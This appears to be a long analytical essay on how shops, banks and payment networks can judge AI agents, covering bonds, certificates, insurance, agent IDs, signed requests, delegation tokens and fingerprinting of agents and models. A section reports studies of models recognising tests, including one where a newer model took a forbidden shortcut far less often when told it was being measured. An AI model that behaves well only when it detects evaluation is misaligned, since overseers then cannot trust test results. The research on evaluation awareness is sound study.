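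$$B\,[(1-m)\varepsilon + mq]$$

Posting the $500 bond has an expected cost below the $10 value of access if the agent misbehaves in less than about 2% of dealings. Deployers that know their agents' rates will therefore post it only for agents below that threshold. They also have a reason to improve their agents, since each percentage point less misconduct saves them $2.45 per dealing.

A deployer that doesn't know how often its agent misbehaves may post the bond by mistake. If it thinks the rate is 1% of dealings, it expects to lose $7.45. If the true rate is 10%, its expected loss is $29.50, which is $19.50 more than access is worth. It might notice after a hundred dealings, when it had lost about six bonds instead of the one or two it expected. But if the flaw appears only in rare conditions, the deployer could go years before losing its first bond.

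In these cases the bond shows what the deployer believes about its agent, which may be wrong. Mittal's theory has the same limitation because it assumes that providers know how reliable they are, yet the paper's main concern is agents that are confidently mistaken about their own abilities.

The institution would still recover an average of $250 per incident, since it catches half of all misconduct. That could be far too little for a bank that gives agents access to its payment systems.

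### Certificates and models that recognise tests

If deployers don't know how their agents will behave, an independent evaluator could test the agents and issue certificates. A certificate separates good agents from bad ones only if it is harder for bad ones to obtain.

Suppose a trustworthy agent passes the test 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30% of the time. A certificate is worth $10,000 to either deployer, and both can retake the test as often as they like. The deployer of the untrustworthy agent needs about 3.3 attempts on average, so a fee above $3,000 per attempt will deter it. The deployer of the trustworthy agent will pay up to $9,500 per attempt. If untrustworthy agents learned to pass 80% of the time, the fee would have to be between $8,000 and $9,500. If they passed as often as trustworthy agents, no fee would deter only their deployers.

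An untrustworthy agent could pass that often if it recognised the test and behaved well only during it. Current models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal states of six models.

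It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they were hiding bad behaviour from the testers. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Some of the poor results may therefore have come from models misunderstanding the test's purpose.

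Another experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The newer version took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt said that the task measured behaviour. The older version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a model's sensitivity to tests can change from one version to the next.

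Developers could measure more systematically how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported signs that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely reported whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

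An institution therefore can't discount every certificate by a set amount, because the error could go in either direction. Some evaluators may refuse to certify at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Evidence from real use avoids much of this problem, but OpenAI says on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence because users' conversations are private. The company that sells a model therefore usually has the best evidence about it. An institution has some evidence from its own past dealings, which it can compare with what a certificate led it to expect.

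The evaluator may also be dishonest. Mittal suggests that evaluators publish test records that anyone can reproduce, post bonds of their own, and lose credibility with clients whose later results are worse than predicted. Mittal acknowledges that a provider and an evaluator could still profit from colluding for a while, and that public records wouldn't expose a biased choice of tests. Making tests reproducible also makes them harder to keep unrecognisable, since a developer can train its model on any test it can rerun.

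### Insurance and liability

An insurer that covers institutions' losses has a financial reason to find out how risky an agent is. Suppose each act of misconduct costs $200. Without overheads, the insurer would charge $0.40 per dealing for an agent that misbehaves 0.2% of the time and $10 for one that misbehaves 5% of the time. Institutions could then infer the insurer's estimate of an agent's risk from its premium. If the insurer couldn't distinguish the two agents, it would charge the same premium for both, and having insurance would show only that the deployer had paid for it.

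Insurers can get deployers to reveal what they know by offering a choice of policies. For example, an insurer could take $1 off the premium if the deployer agrees to pay the first $100 of any loss. That promise costs the safer agent's deployer an average of $0.20 per dealing and the other deployer $5, so only the first should accept. As with bonds, this fails if deployers don't know their agents' rates. Full insurance weakens a deployer's reason to take care, and an insurer that covers thousands of agents on one model version could go bankrupt if they all failed at once.

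A deployer can also promise to pay for any harm its agent causes. This works like a bond, except that the deployer pays only after harm occurs, so an honest company doesn't have to tie up money. But the institution must be able to find the deployer and collect. In the earlier example, the promise would have to put more than $200 at risk, which is impossible for someone who owns only $150 or can disappear. For small sums, going to court may cost more than the institution would recover.

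Accepting liability can signal that an agent is trustworthy only if its deployer could have refused. If the law already makes all deployers liable, a promise to pay adds no information about which agents to trust, although the law may still discourage misconduct.

### Accepting monitoring or narrower permissions

A deployer could let the institution see its agent's activity log, or agree that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. These measures take away most of what a dishonest agent hoped to gain, while an honest agent loses some privacy or convenience.

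They also make bonds cheaper. If monitoring raises the chance of catching misconduct from 50% to 90%, the minimum bond falls from $200 to about $111. If a rule about refunds reduces the gain from misconduct from $90 to $5, the minimum falls to $30.

Accepting these limits doesn't prove that an agent is honest, since a dishonest agent might also accept them to get restricted access. But if the limits leave little opportunity for harm, the institution has less need to know whether the agent is honest. Narrow permissions also protect against flawed models and hijacked agents, which a bond wouldn't deter.

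A model's ability to recognise observation is also less of a problem when the observation never stops, because a model that behaves better when it detects monitoring should then behave better all the time. An institution shouldn't rely on this alone, since the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests.

### What happens when no signal works

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explained how hidden quality can destroy a market. If buyers can't tell bad used cars ("lemons") from good ones, they will pay only for average quality. Owners of the best cars then refuse to sell, average quality falls, and more owners withdraw.

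Suppose a bank wants to hire one of five outside agents to review contracts. Their reviews are worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 to the bank, and each costs its deployer 80% of that to provide. If the bank could see quality, it could profitably hire any of them. Since it can't, it offers the average value, $30. The two best reviews cost $32 and $40 to provide, so their deployers leave. The other three are worth $20 on average, so the bank lowers its offer to $20. That doesn't cover the $24 cost of the best one left, so its deployer leaves too. The offer then falls to $15, the deployer with costs of $16 leaves, and only the worst agent remains.

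Mittal shows that the market can also unravel without anyone leaving. If customers can't recognise reliability, providers gain no extra business by paying for it, so they stop. In a simulation, half of the providers initially invested in reliability. Those providers succeeded 92% of the time and the others 55%. Without verification, investment nearly stopped within a few rounds and reliability fell to 55%. With tests that imposed a penalty of 1.5 times the gain from overclaiming, reliability stayed near 92%. Mittal chose these numbers and queried no real AI models, so the simulation only illustrates the theory.

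The danger is probably greatest for honesty towards institutions, as it is with self-confirming distrust, because an agent's own users have little reason to pay for that honesty.

Paying agents by results can restore some of their incentive to invest in training. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a market where AI agents with hidden skills could either bid for work or spend time training. The agents trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work than when they received a flat fee.

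### How people choose when AI quality is hidden

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to hidden quality and partial labels. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten on each of three tasks: classifying images of skin, assessing loan applications and detecting fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") only 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

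Some participants saw labels showing each system's accuracy in outside tests. All the good systems had high-accuracy labels, so a low-accuracy label always identified a lemon. But a third of the lemons also had high-accuracy labels.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Share of lemons among systems with a high-accuracy label | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.4 |
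| 6 | 33% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 75% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

The labels hardly changed how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid lemons when they did delegate. They helped less in markets with more lemons, so the value of the same imperfect evidence depended on the base rate, as it did with the photo check on refund claims.

Participants without labels learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. They therefore delegated too little in the best market and too much in the worst.

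Erlei and colleagues also gave one group full information in the market with nine lemons, so these participants could always identify the good system. They earned 91.4 coins more per ten decisions than participants with no information. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was much more accurate than most people. Even a perfect signal might not persuade a cautious refund desk to accept trustworthy agents.

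The experiment is weaker evidence about institutions and alignment, because participants were choosing a capable assistant for themselves and the simulated systems had no reason to deceive them. Prices and the number of lemons were fixed, so the study couldn't show whether good providers would leave the market.

### Who is shut out when signals are expensive

An honest deployer will stay away if signalling costs more than access is worth. With the $500 bond, the expected cost of wrongful penalties is $5, so the bond excludes any honest agent for which access is worth less than $5. A bond just above $200 would reduce the expected cost to about $2. The smallest bond that deters dishonest agents is therefore best, as with the stakes in Gatta and colleagues' model.

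An institution's errors can also affect some honest agents more than others. If it wrongly penalises 4% of honest agents from deployers with poor logs, the $500 bond costs each of these agents an average of $20 for access worth $10. They would stay away even though they are as honest as the agents that post the bond.

Certificates favour large deployers because the fee doesn't depend on how much business a deployer does. A $5,000 certificate adds half a cent to each transaction if there are a million of them, but $5 if there are a thousand. The fee could exclude someone who built an agent at home for their own shopping, however careful they were.

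Established agents have a similar advantage when ratings serve as signals. In the market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, the highest-rated agents won a disproportionate share of jobs, especially when each could do many at once. With only one type of job, inequality between agents was 0.70 on a scale from 0 (all get the same amount of work) to 1 (one gets everything). It fell to 0.24 with 64 types of job and a separate rating for each, which gave more agents a chance to specialise.

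Agents that can't provide a signal may end up worse off than if it had never existed. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 agents in a class are honest, and 900 of those post a bond that no dishonest agent would post. Only half of the 100 agents without a bond are honest, so the base rate for their group falls from 95% to 50%. The gift card shop could still serve the honest ones if it had the perfect $0.50 check, but with the error-prone version it would refuse all 100.

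An institution can limit this harm by giving agents without a bond narrow permissions instead of turning them away. Small deployers could also share a bond through an association, as long as it can expel careless members. Where an accurate check costs $0.50, the institution should check the agent instead of requiring a bond, because even the smallest bond that works costs an honest agent about $2 per dealing.

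## What do agent identifiers and credentials prove?

A bond, a certificate or a long clean record is useful only if the institution can tell that it belongs to the agent making the request. Identifiers and credentials can show this, but each kind supports only some of the claims that matter. Suppose an agent sends the refund desk a credential along with its photo of a cracked lamp. The credential could support any of four claims.

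| Claim | Evidence for it | What can go wrong even if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | The deployer's digital signature | The deployer is careless, or its customer is lying |
| Who authorised it | A permission from the customer, with limits and an expiry date | The customer is lying, or someone has hijacked the agent and stays within the limits |
| What it is made of | Proof of the model, prompt and tools | The same parts behave badly in a new situation |
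| How it will behave | Only indirect evidence, such as records, tests and bonds | The agent behaves differently this time |

The most important question for the desk is how the agent will behave, and no credential can prove that because it concerns the future. The other facts are useful mainly for working out whose record to consult and whom to hold responsible.

### IDs for single sessions

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one customer's chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history and can also lead to information about others of the same type.

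An ID has an identifier, which is a unique string for the instance, and attributes, which are any useful facts the ID contains or links to. One ID can carry information about both the individual instance and the classes it belongs to. A list of past incidents, for example, might cover this session, this user, one version of GPT-4 in its dealings with hospitals, or every version of GPT-4.

When a request first arrives, information about the agent's class will usually matter more than information about the instance. A new session has no history, and under this definition even regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance. An instance that lasts ten minutes can't build a record of 700 clean purchases.

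The identifier itself becomes more useful after something goes wrong. An investigator can use it to find out which session made a false claim and whom to contact to shut that session down. If one agent has started 300 others, each filing a single refund claim, links from their IDs to the original agent would show that the claims have a common source.

An institution can trust an ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, forged it in the author's name or attached it to the wrong agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology, such as encryption and digital signatures, could prevent much of this. But the institution must also trust the ID's author, and cryptography doesn't help with that, because a dishonest deployer can put a valid signature on a false incident history.

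They recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions. They also thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests those agents can make.

A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), separates the ID from two processes that supply its contents. Identity binding means confirming who a person or company is and linking them to the agent, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. The linked party could be the user, or an employer or insurer that accepts some of the responsibility. Certification means making, checking and withdrawing claims about an instance of the agent, such as which tools it can use.

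They note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A deployer gains little from issuing IDs that nobody reads, whereas a shop that can undo an agent's purchases benefits even if no other shop can.

### What a signed web request shows

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets agents and other bots sign the requests they send to websites. Without it, a site has little to go on. Any program can send the name of a well-known agent, and network addresses are confusing because cloud companies rent them out to many customers. The protocol's current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), works like this:

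1. The deployer creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a directory on its own website.
2. When its agent sends a request to a shop, the software adds the directory's address, the signature, and a note of what the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires.
3. The shop fetches the directory, or uses a recent copy, and finds the key that the note identifies.
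4. The shop uses that key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the parts of the request that the signature covers.

A successful check proves that someone who holds a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. The shop can then keep a record under the directory's address and limit or block requests from it. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop learns who runs the agent only if it already knows who owns the web address. It learns nothing about the model, which the deployer can replace without changing keys.

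Even so, a signature can change the shop's decision by keeping impostors out of a good class. Suppose 99.5% of the genuine requests from a well-known shopping agent are honest, but one in ten requests made in its name is forged, and half of the forgeries are dishonest. (The numbers here and below are invented.) Without signatures, only 94.6% of the requests in the class are honest, and with the error-prone $0.50 check described earlier, the shop would refuse them all. With signatures, it can separate out the genuine requests and earn about $1.09 on each.

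The basic signature must cover the shop's web address but need not cover the page or the content of the message. Anyone who saw a signed request could therefore reuse its signature on a different request to the same shop until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. This risk is small if agents only read product pages, as most automated traffic does. A refund desk should require a signature that also covers the content, because otherwise someone could attach a copied signature to a message with a different card number.

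Stolen keys are also hard to cancel. The deployer can delete a key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. The protocol is for honest deployers that want sites to recognise them. A deployer can still abandon an address with a bad record and set up another, so sites have to treat new addresses with caution.

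According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026. The group intends it to become a standard, but it is still a draft. Of the thirty agent products that Staufer and colleagues studied at the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, but few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of that month. For now, a missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a request is fake.

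Some sites may also treat signing itself as a mark of quality. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for a large share of the web, announced a setting that lets business customers apply one rule to all the signed agents on its list. This is trust by class, with a very broad class. Since a fraudster can sign requests as easily as anyone else, being on the list is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy unless Cloudflare removes agents that misbehave.

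### Who authorised the request

A deployer's signature doesn't identify the user or show what the user allowed the agent to do. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a remedy, authenticated delegation, in which the user gives the agent a verifiable permission with stated limits. Their proposal builds on the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that South and others wrote for the OpenID Foundation later that year, recommended that agents openly act on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user.

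Chowdhury gives a detailed credential design for websites that sell articles. The company that manages the user's login issues a token that specifies the deployer, the website, what the agent may do there and when the permission ends. The website checks the token together with the deployer's signature, so a thief who copies the token can't use it through another deployer's agent. In Chowdhury's prototype, the whole exchange added less than a thousandth of a second per request.

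A refund desk could use a similar token. Suppose it allows an agent to request a refund for one lamp, payable only to the original card, before Friday. If the agent reads a planted instruction and asks the desk to pay a stranger's card, the request fails the check. If the agent claims that an intact lamp is cracked, the request passes, because the customer allowed the agent to ask for that refund. Delegation therefore limits what a hijacker can do but does little to prevent lies. Chowdhury similarly notes that when an agent declares its purpose to a website, a signature shows who made the declaration but not whether it is true.

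A permission can also help settle disputes. If a customer says an agent bought a blazer by mistake, the shop can check whether the permission covered the purchase.

Institutions can also track users without knowing their names. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how agents come between websites and their users. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's customers can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users.

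Suppose 1,000 people each make ten purchases a month from the gift card shop through the same agent. Of these people, 980 are always honest and 20 always cheat.

| What the shop can see | Policy | Cost of checks | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer | Check all 10,000 requests | $5,000 | $14,600 |
| Each account | Check each account's first request and block the cheats | $500 | $19,100 |

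Telling the accounts apart is worth $4,500 a month here, even though the shop never learns anyone's name. Opening new accounts wouldn't help the cheats, because the shop checks every newcomer. But a cheat could get past the check by making one honest purchase first, so in practice the shop would have to keep checking each account for longer.

Standards for delegation are less advanced than those for signing. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to work on them but, according to Rijo, hasn't named its members. The IETF's meeting in San Francisco in late 2026 included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability. Flanagan (2026) discusses the meeting in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* and points out that internet engineers have worked on delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and that AI agents mostly raise the same unsolved problems at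 greater speed and scale.

### Know Your Agent in payments

Payment companies are starting to develop Know Your Agent checks. In *‘Know your agent’*, Gordon (2026) reports that an executive at Ant Group's technology arm said a bank should ask who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. None of these questions covers which model the agent runs on or how well it keeps to its instructions. Know Your Agent schemes are therefore mostly a way to find the responsible person or company.

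On 6 September 2026 Ant International, a global payments business, announced that it had begun working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework meant to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise the same trusted agents. They will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. The collaboration is just starting, and there is no evidence yet of how well a shared scheme would work.

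A common framework could spare new deployers from having to introduce themselves to every network separately. It could also help end self-confirming distrust of a class. The biggest card networks together might provide enough of the access to break the cycle in the Coate and Loury example, but only if they made recognition depend on a test of safety as well as a known owner.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots. In the first, which already handles real payments, AI agents pay invoices the buyer has approved. The supplier's platform, Billtrust, recognises the agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and the buyer's platform, BILL, then completes the payment.

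The second pilot is between Hyundai Card and Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. A Hyundai Card agent managed the euros in a Frankfurt account and could ask to exchange currency. Hyundai Card had signed a mandate setting out what the agent was allowed to request. An agent at Kinexys verified the other agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. It then either made the trade, passed the request to a person, or refused it.

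In both pilots, established companies had arranged in advance to deal with each other, and the first phase of the Kinexys pilot had only one agent on each side. The pilots are useful evidence that the technology works, but a shop faces a harder problem when an agent comes from a deployer it has never heard of.

Identification may bring a more immediate benefit by reducing false alarms. An executive at a payments firm told Daly that fraud systems might flag a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, although this is normal for an agent. Few honest people shop that way, so the purchase is suspicious if the shopper is human. But it is almost no evidence of fraud by an agent, since honest and dishonest agents both run on servers at all hours. The bank's old warning signs may therefore mislead it until it knows whether the shopper is a human or an agent.

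*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends three checks. The service first verifies the operator's signature and refuses any agent without one. It then confirms that the person's permission covers the exact action. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible.

That is stricter than the advice in *IDs for AI Systems* to admit agents without IDs, and it may be hard to enforce. Loosemore warns that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where a service may not be able to tell them from the customer. Turning away unsigned agents would encourage deployers to disguise them, as with the refund desk that refused every declared agent. Limits on the action avoid this problem because they apply to everyone. A $100 cap also limits a hijacked agent with valid credentials.

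### Proving that someone is responsible without naming them

A customer may not want every shop to know who is behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that keeps this information from all businesses but lets legal authorities find it. The researchers helped build the system and planned to open it to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

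A person first proves their identity, partly through a facial check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The person can then register any number of agents with the centre, which gives each one a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the agent. When a service asks for proof of this, the agent presents it and the service keeps a record.

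If an agent commits fraud, a legal authority can require the centre to hand over the agent's reference number and then require the ministry to match it to a name.

| | Knows the agent | Knows the reference number | Knows the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Yes | No | No |
| State Information Center | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ministry of Public Security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal authority, after both disclosures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

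He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. A thief who broke into one body's database would get only half of the connection. But both bodies belong to the same state, and only law and procedure protect against the authorities improperly compelling both to hand over their halves. The system doesn't notify people when the authorities identify them, and no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to look for abuse. He and colleagues accept that a cryptographic design, in which several parties must cooperate to reveal a name, would resist abuse better. They say the system is defensible only where courts or other institutions credibly constrain the authorities, and they don't judge whether China meets that condition.

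The system supports little beyond the claim that a verified person is responsible for the agent. He and colleagues argue that victims most need someone to hold responsible, because a cheat's bad reputation doesn't repay them. But a shop can't sue someone it can't identify, so it must first persuade the authorities to act. If they traced only one in 50 gift card frauds, the penalty would have to exceed $10,000 to deter a $200 theft.

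The system also makes repeat offenders harder to exclude. A shop can block one agent, but the same person can register another, and the shop can't tell that both belong to the same person. He et al. concede that reputation can't accumulate across a person's agents. The State Information Center could cut off all of a person's agents at once without learning the person's name, but only at the formal request of an authorised government agency.

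A criminal could also pay someone else to pass the identity check. Suppose this costs $500, and each agent registered in that person's name steals $200 before a shop blocks it. A hundred agents would bring in $20,000. If every agent needed an identity check on a new person, the criminal would lose $300 on each agent. If the authorities instead cut off all the person's agents after three frauds, the criminal would make only $100. This kind of privacy therefore needs a fast way to act on shops' complaints.

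Chowdhury's delegation tokens use a pseudonym that stays the same for one person at one website but differs between websites. A shop could block a dishonest customer however many agents the customer used, but shops couldn't combine their records. The Chinese system instead gives each agent the same public identifier everywhere, so shops can combine their records on an agent but can't block the person behind it. Both designs hide the customer's name. A shop that mostly worries about repeat refund fraud would do better with the pseudonym.

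PACT, a project of Cloudflare and browser makers, would reveal even less. According to TechSpot (2026), it is meant to show a website that someone has vouched for a visitor without identifying the visitor or whoever vouched. But a site that can't see who vouched can't give more weight to careful vouching than to careless vouching, so it has to judge all vouched-for visitors as one class.

### Which credentials support which kind of trust

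A credential supports class-based trust if many agents share it, and individual trust if it lets an institution recognise the same agent or user again.

| Credential | Who runs the agent | Who authorised it | What it is made of | Kind of trust it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Yes, if the site knows who owns the address | No | No | Class: all agents that sign under one address |
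| Hashed User ID | No | The same account as before, but no name | No | Individual: one account |
| Delegation token or signed mandate | Yes, together with a signature | Yes, with limits | No | Individual: one permission, or one user if the pseudonym lasts |
| China's identity layer | A verified person, but no name | The same person | No | Class at first, then individual as an agent's record grows |
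| Session ID | If the author includes it | If the author includes it | If the author includes it | Class before a dealing, individual after an incident |

These credentials work best together. A shop could use the deployer's signature to choose its starting estimate for a new customer, a lasting pseudonym to adjust that estimate as the customer makes purchases, and a signed permission to cap the loss if somebody hijacks the agent. The shop would not need to learn the customer's name.

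The table's column for what the agent is made of is nearly empty. A session ID could name the model, but the shop would have to trust the author's claim, and the ERC-8004 registries described earlier have the same gap. If a developer announced that one version of its model was filing false refund claims, a shop with every credential in the table might still not know which of its customers' agents ran on that version.

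## Can an institution find out which model or product it is dealing with?

An institution needs to identify the agents that run on a flawed model version and also prevent other agents from falsely claiming to run on a good one. If that claim is easy to make, impostors can make the class worse even though its real members haven't changed.

Suppose the gift card shop trusts a class that is 99.9% honest and earns $1.80 per request without any checks. Impostors then start using the class's name. They send one request in 20, and only half of their requests are honest. (The numbers are again invented.) The share of honest requests under that name falls to:

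$$0.95 \times 0.999 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.974$$

If the shop kept trusting the name, it would now lose about $3.24 per request. With the error-prone $0.50 check, it can still earn $0.22 per request. The impostors send 5% of the requests but about 96% of the dishonest ones. A perfect $0.50 check would be worth buying for the whole class even if impostors sent only three requests in a thousand.

Reliable proof of the label would be worth about $1.49 per request to this shop. If the shop had the perfect check, it could catch the impostors' frauds one at a time, so the proof would be worth less than 30 cents.

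A signed request authenticates the deployer's name but not the model. Asking the agent doesn't help much either. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves, ten times each, and only 8% of the replies named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as "gpt-4o-mini" every time, although nobody had told it to lie.

### Recognising a product by how it browses

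Websites can also try to recognise an agent from the traces it leaves, which researchers call fingerprinting. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each product made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks for comparison.

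Browser settings, such as screen size and fonts, often failed to distinguish products that ran in similar browsers on the same computer, but behaviour distinguished them almost perfectly. For example, some products pasted text while others typed it. No product moved the pointer gradually across the page as people do. A classifier that used both browser settings and behaviour made no mistakes on the test visits.

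Those visits involved the same tasks as the training data. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.93 and 0.97 when it also used browser settings.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agent systems, with 30 runs each, and also identified all of them correctly from complete visits. Three of the six were open-source frameworks running on the same model, so the differences between them came from their scaffolds. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical at the network level, and only their behaviour on the page distinguished them. Identification is much less reliable for a site that has to decide early, since the classifier's score was only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

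An institution can sometimes identify an agent from technical details of its connection and browser, without observing its behaviour. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,383 visits from six web agents, older automated tools and people. Network addresses alone identified the right tool 60% of the time, and all the details together did so 99.3% of the time. Agents in the cloud were easier to recognise than agents on a user's own computer, which share that user's address and often the same browser. Stealth modes often made agents easier to spot, because the altered settings were inconsistent with each other.

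These results may not last long. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months, and ChatGPT Agent's browser details changed while Wang and colleagues were studying it. Kang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as agents change, though they didn't test later versions. A site would therefore have to keep collecting new data.

A bigger problem for the shop is that all three classifiers chose from a list of known visitors. An agent that a fraudster built wouldn't be on the list, so the classifier would match it to whichever known visitor it most resembled.

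Even a correct match is limited evidence of how an agent will behave, because these methods identify the product or framework, while the model usually has more influence on behavior. Anyone can also download a genuine copy of an open-source framework, or subscribe to ChatGPT Agent, and use it to deceive people.

Fingerprints are therefore better at exposing false labels than at proving true ones. If a request is labeled as coming from a well-known cloud product but looks like it came from a script on someone's laptop, the shop has a good reason to check it. Existing tools may not make this check for the shop. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven products in *FP-Agent*, probably because that product identifies itself.

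### Recognising the model

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies how to identify the models behind AI-driven cyberattacks. It distinguishes active fingerprinting, where the investigator can question the model, from passive fingerprinting, where the investigator can only watch what it does.

An institution can best identify a model by watching its behaviour when it already knows the scaffold. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded how 14 models browsed Wikipedia and Amazon through one scaffold. Their classifier scored up to 0.96 for the most recognisable model and about 0.75 on average. On a different scaffold, it did little better than guessing, but training it on both scaffolds raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

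The method also needed a lot of evidence. The average score was 0.27 after ten clicks, scrolls or other events, and 0.72 after 100. A refund desk that receives one message would learn almost nothing this way.

Asking questions is much faster. Yan and colleagues replaced the puzzle that a website uses to block bots with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When they asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, for example, Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue 20 times out of 20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time. They recorded how often each model *m* picks each option, and then calculated how likely each model was to give an unknown agent's answers *x*:

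$$P(\text{answers} \mid m) = \prod_i P_m(x_i)$$

The best match is the model with the highest result. If Model A would give each of the observed answers 90% of the time and Model B 30% of the time, one answer triples the odds that the institution is dealing with Model A rather than Model B. Five answers multiply those odds by 243.

The method picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials using ten questions, and it could usually tell versions within the same model family apart. It also worked across scaffolds, identifying the model 99.7% of the time in 28 combinations of four agents and seven models, with 30 answers from each. Each new model version needs its own reference answers.

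Yan and colleagues present this as a security risk, since a malicious website could use it to choose attacks that work on that model. Honest agents therefore have a reason to refuse such questions. A deployer that wants a better label has a reason to make its agent give the expected answers.

Identifying an agent's model is also harder when the model may be unfamiliar. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, designed a test for customers who want to verify the model behind their coding agent. The test gives the agent short programming tasks and records how the agent checks its work, recovers from failures and handles conflicting instructions. Across three scaffolds, it identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy when the correct model was always on the list of candidates. When the researchers added models that weren't on the list, accuracy averaged over listed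 and unlisted models was about 80%.

That difference would matter a lot to the gift card shop. If a test passed 99% of the genuine agents and rejected 90% of the impostors, the shop could trust every agent that passed and earn about $1.20 per request received. If both rates were 80%, the shop would still need the error-prone check for agents that passed, and it would earn about $0.76 per request and turn away at least a fifth of the genuine agents.

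### Checking the model behind an interface

The deployer may not know which model it is using either. Deployers often rent a model through another company's interface, and that company could save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer would notice. One substitute they considered was a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely and gives slightly different answers.

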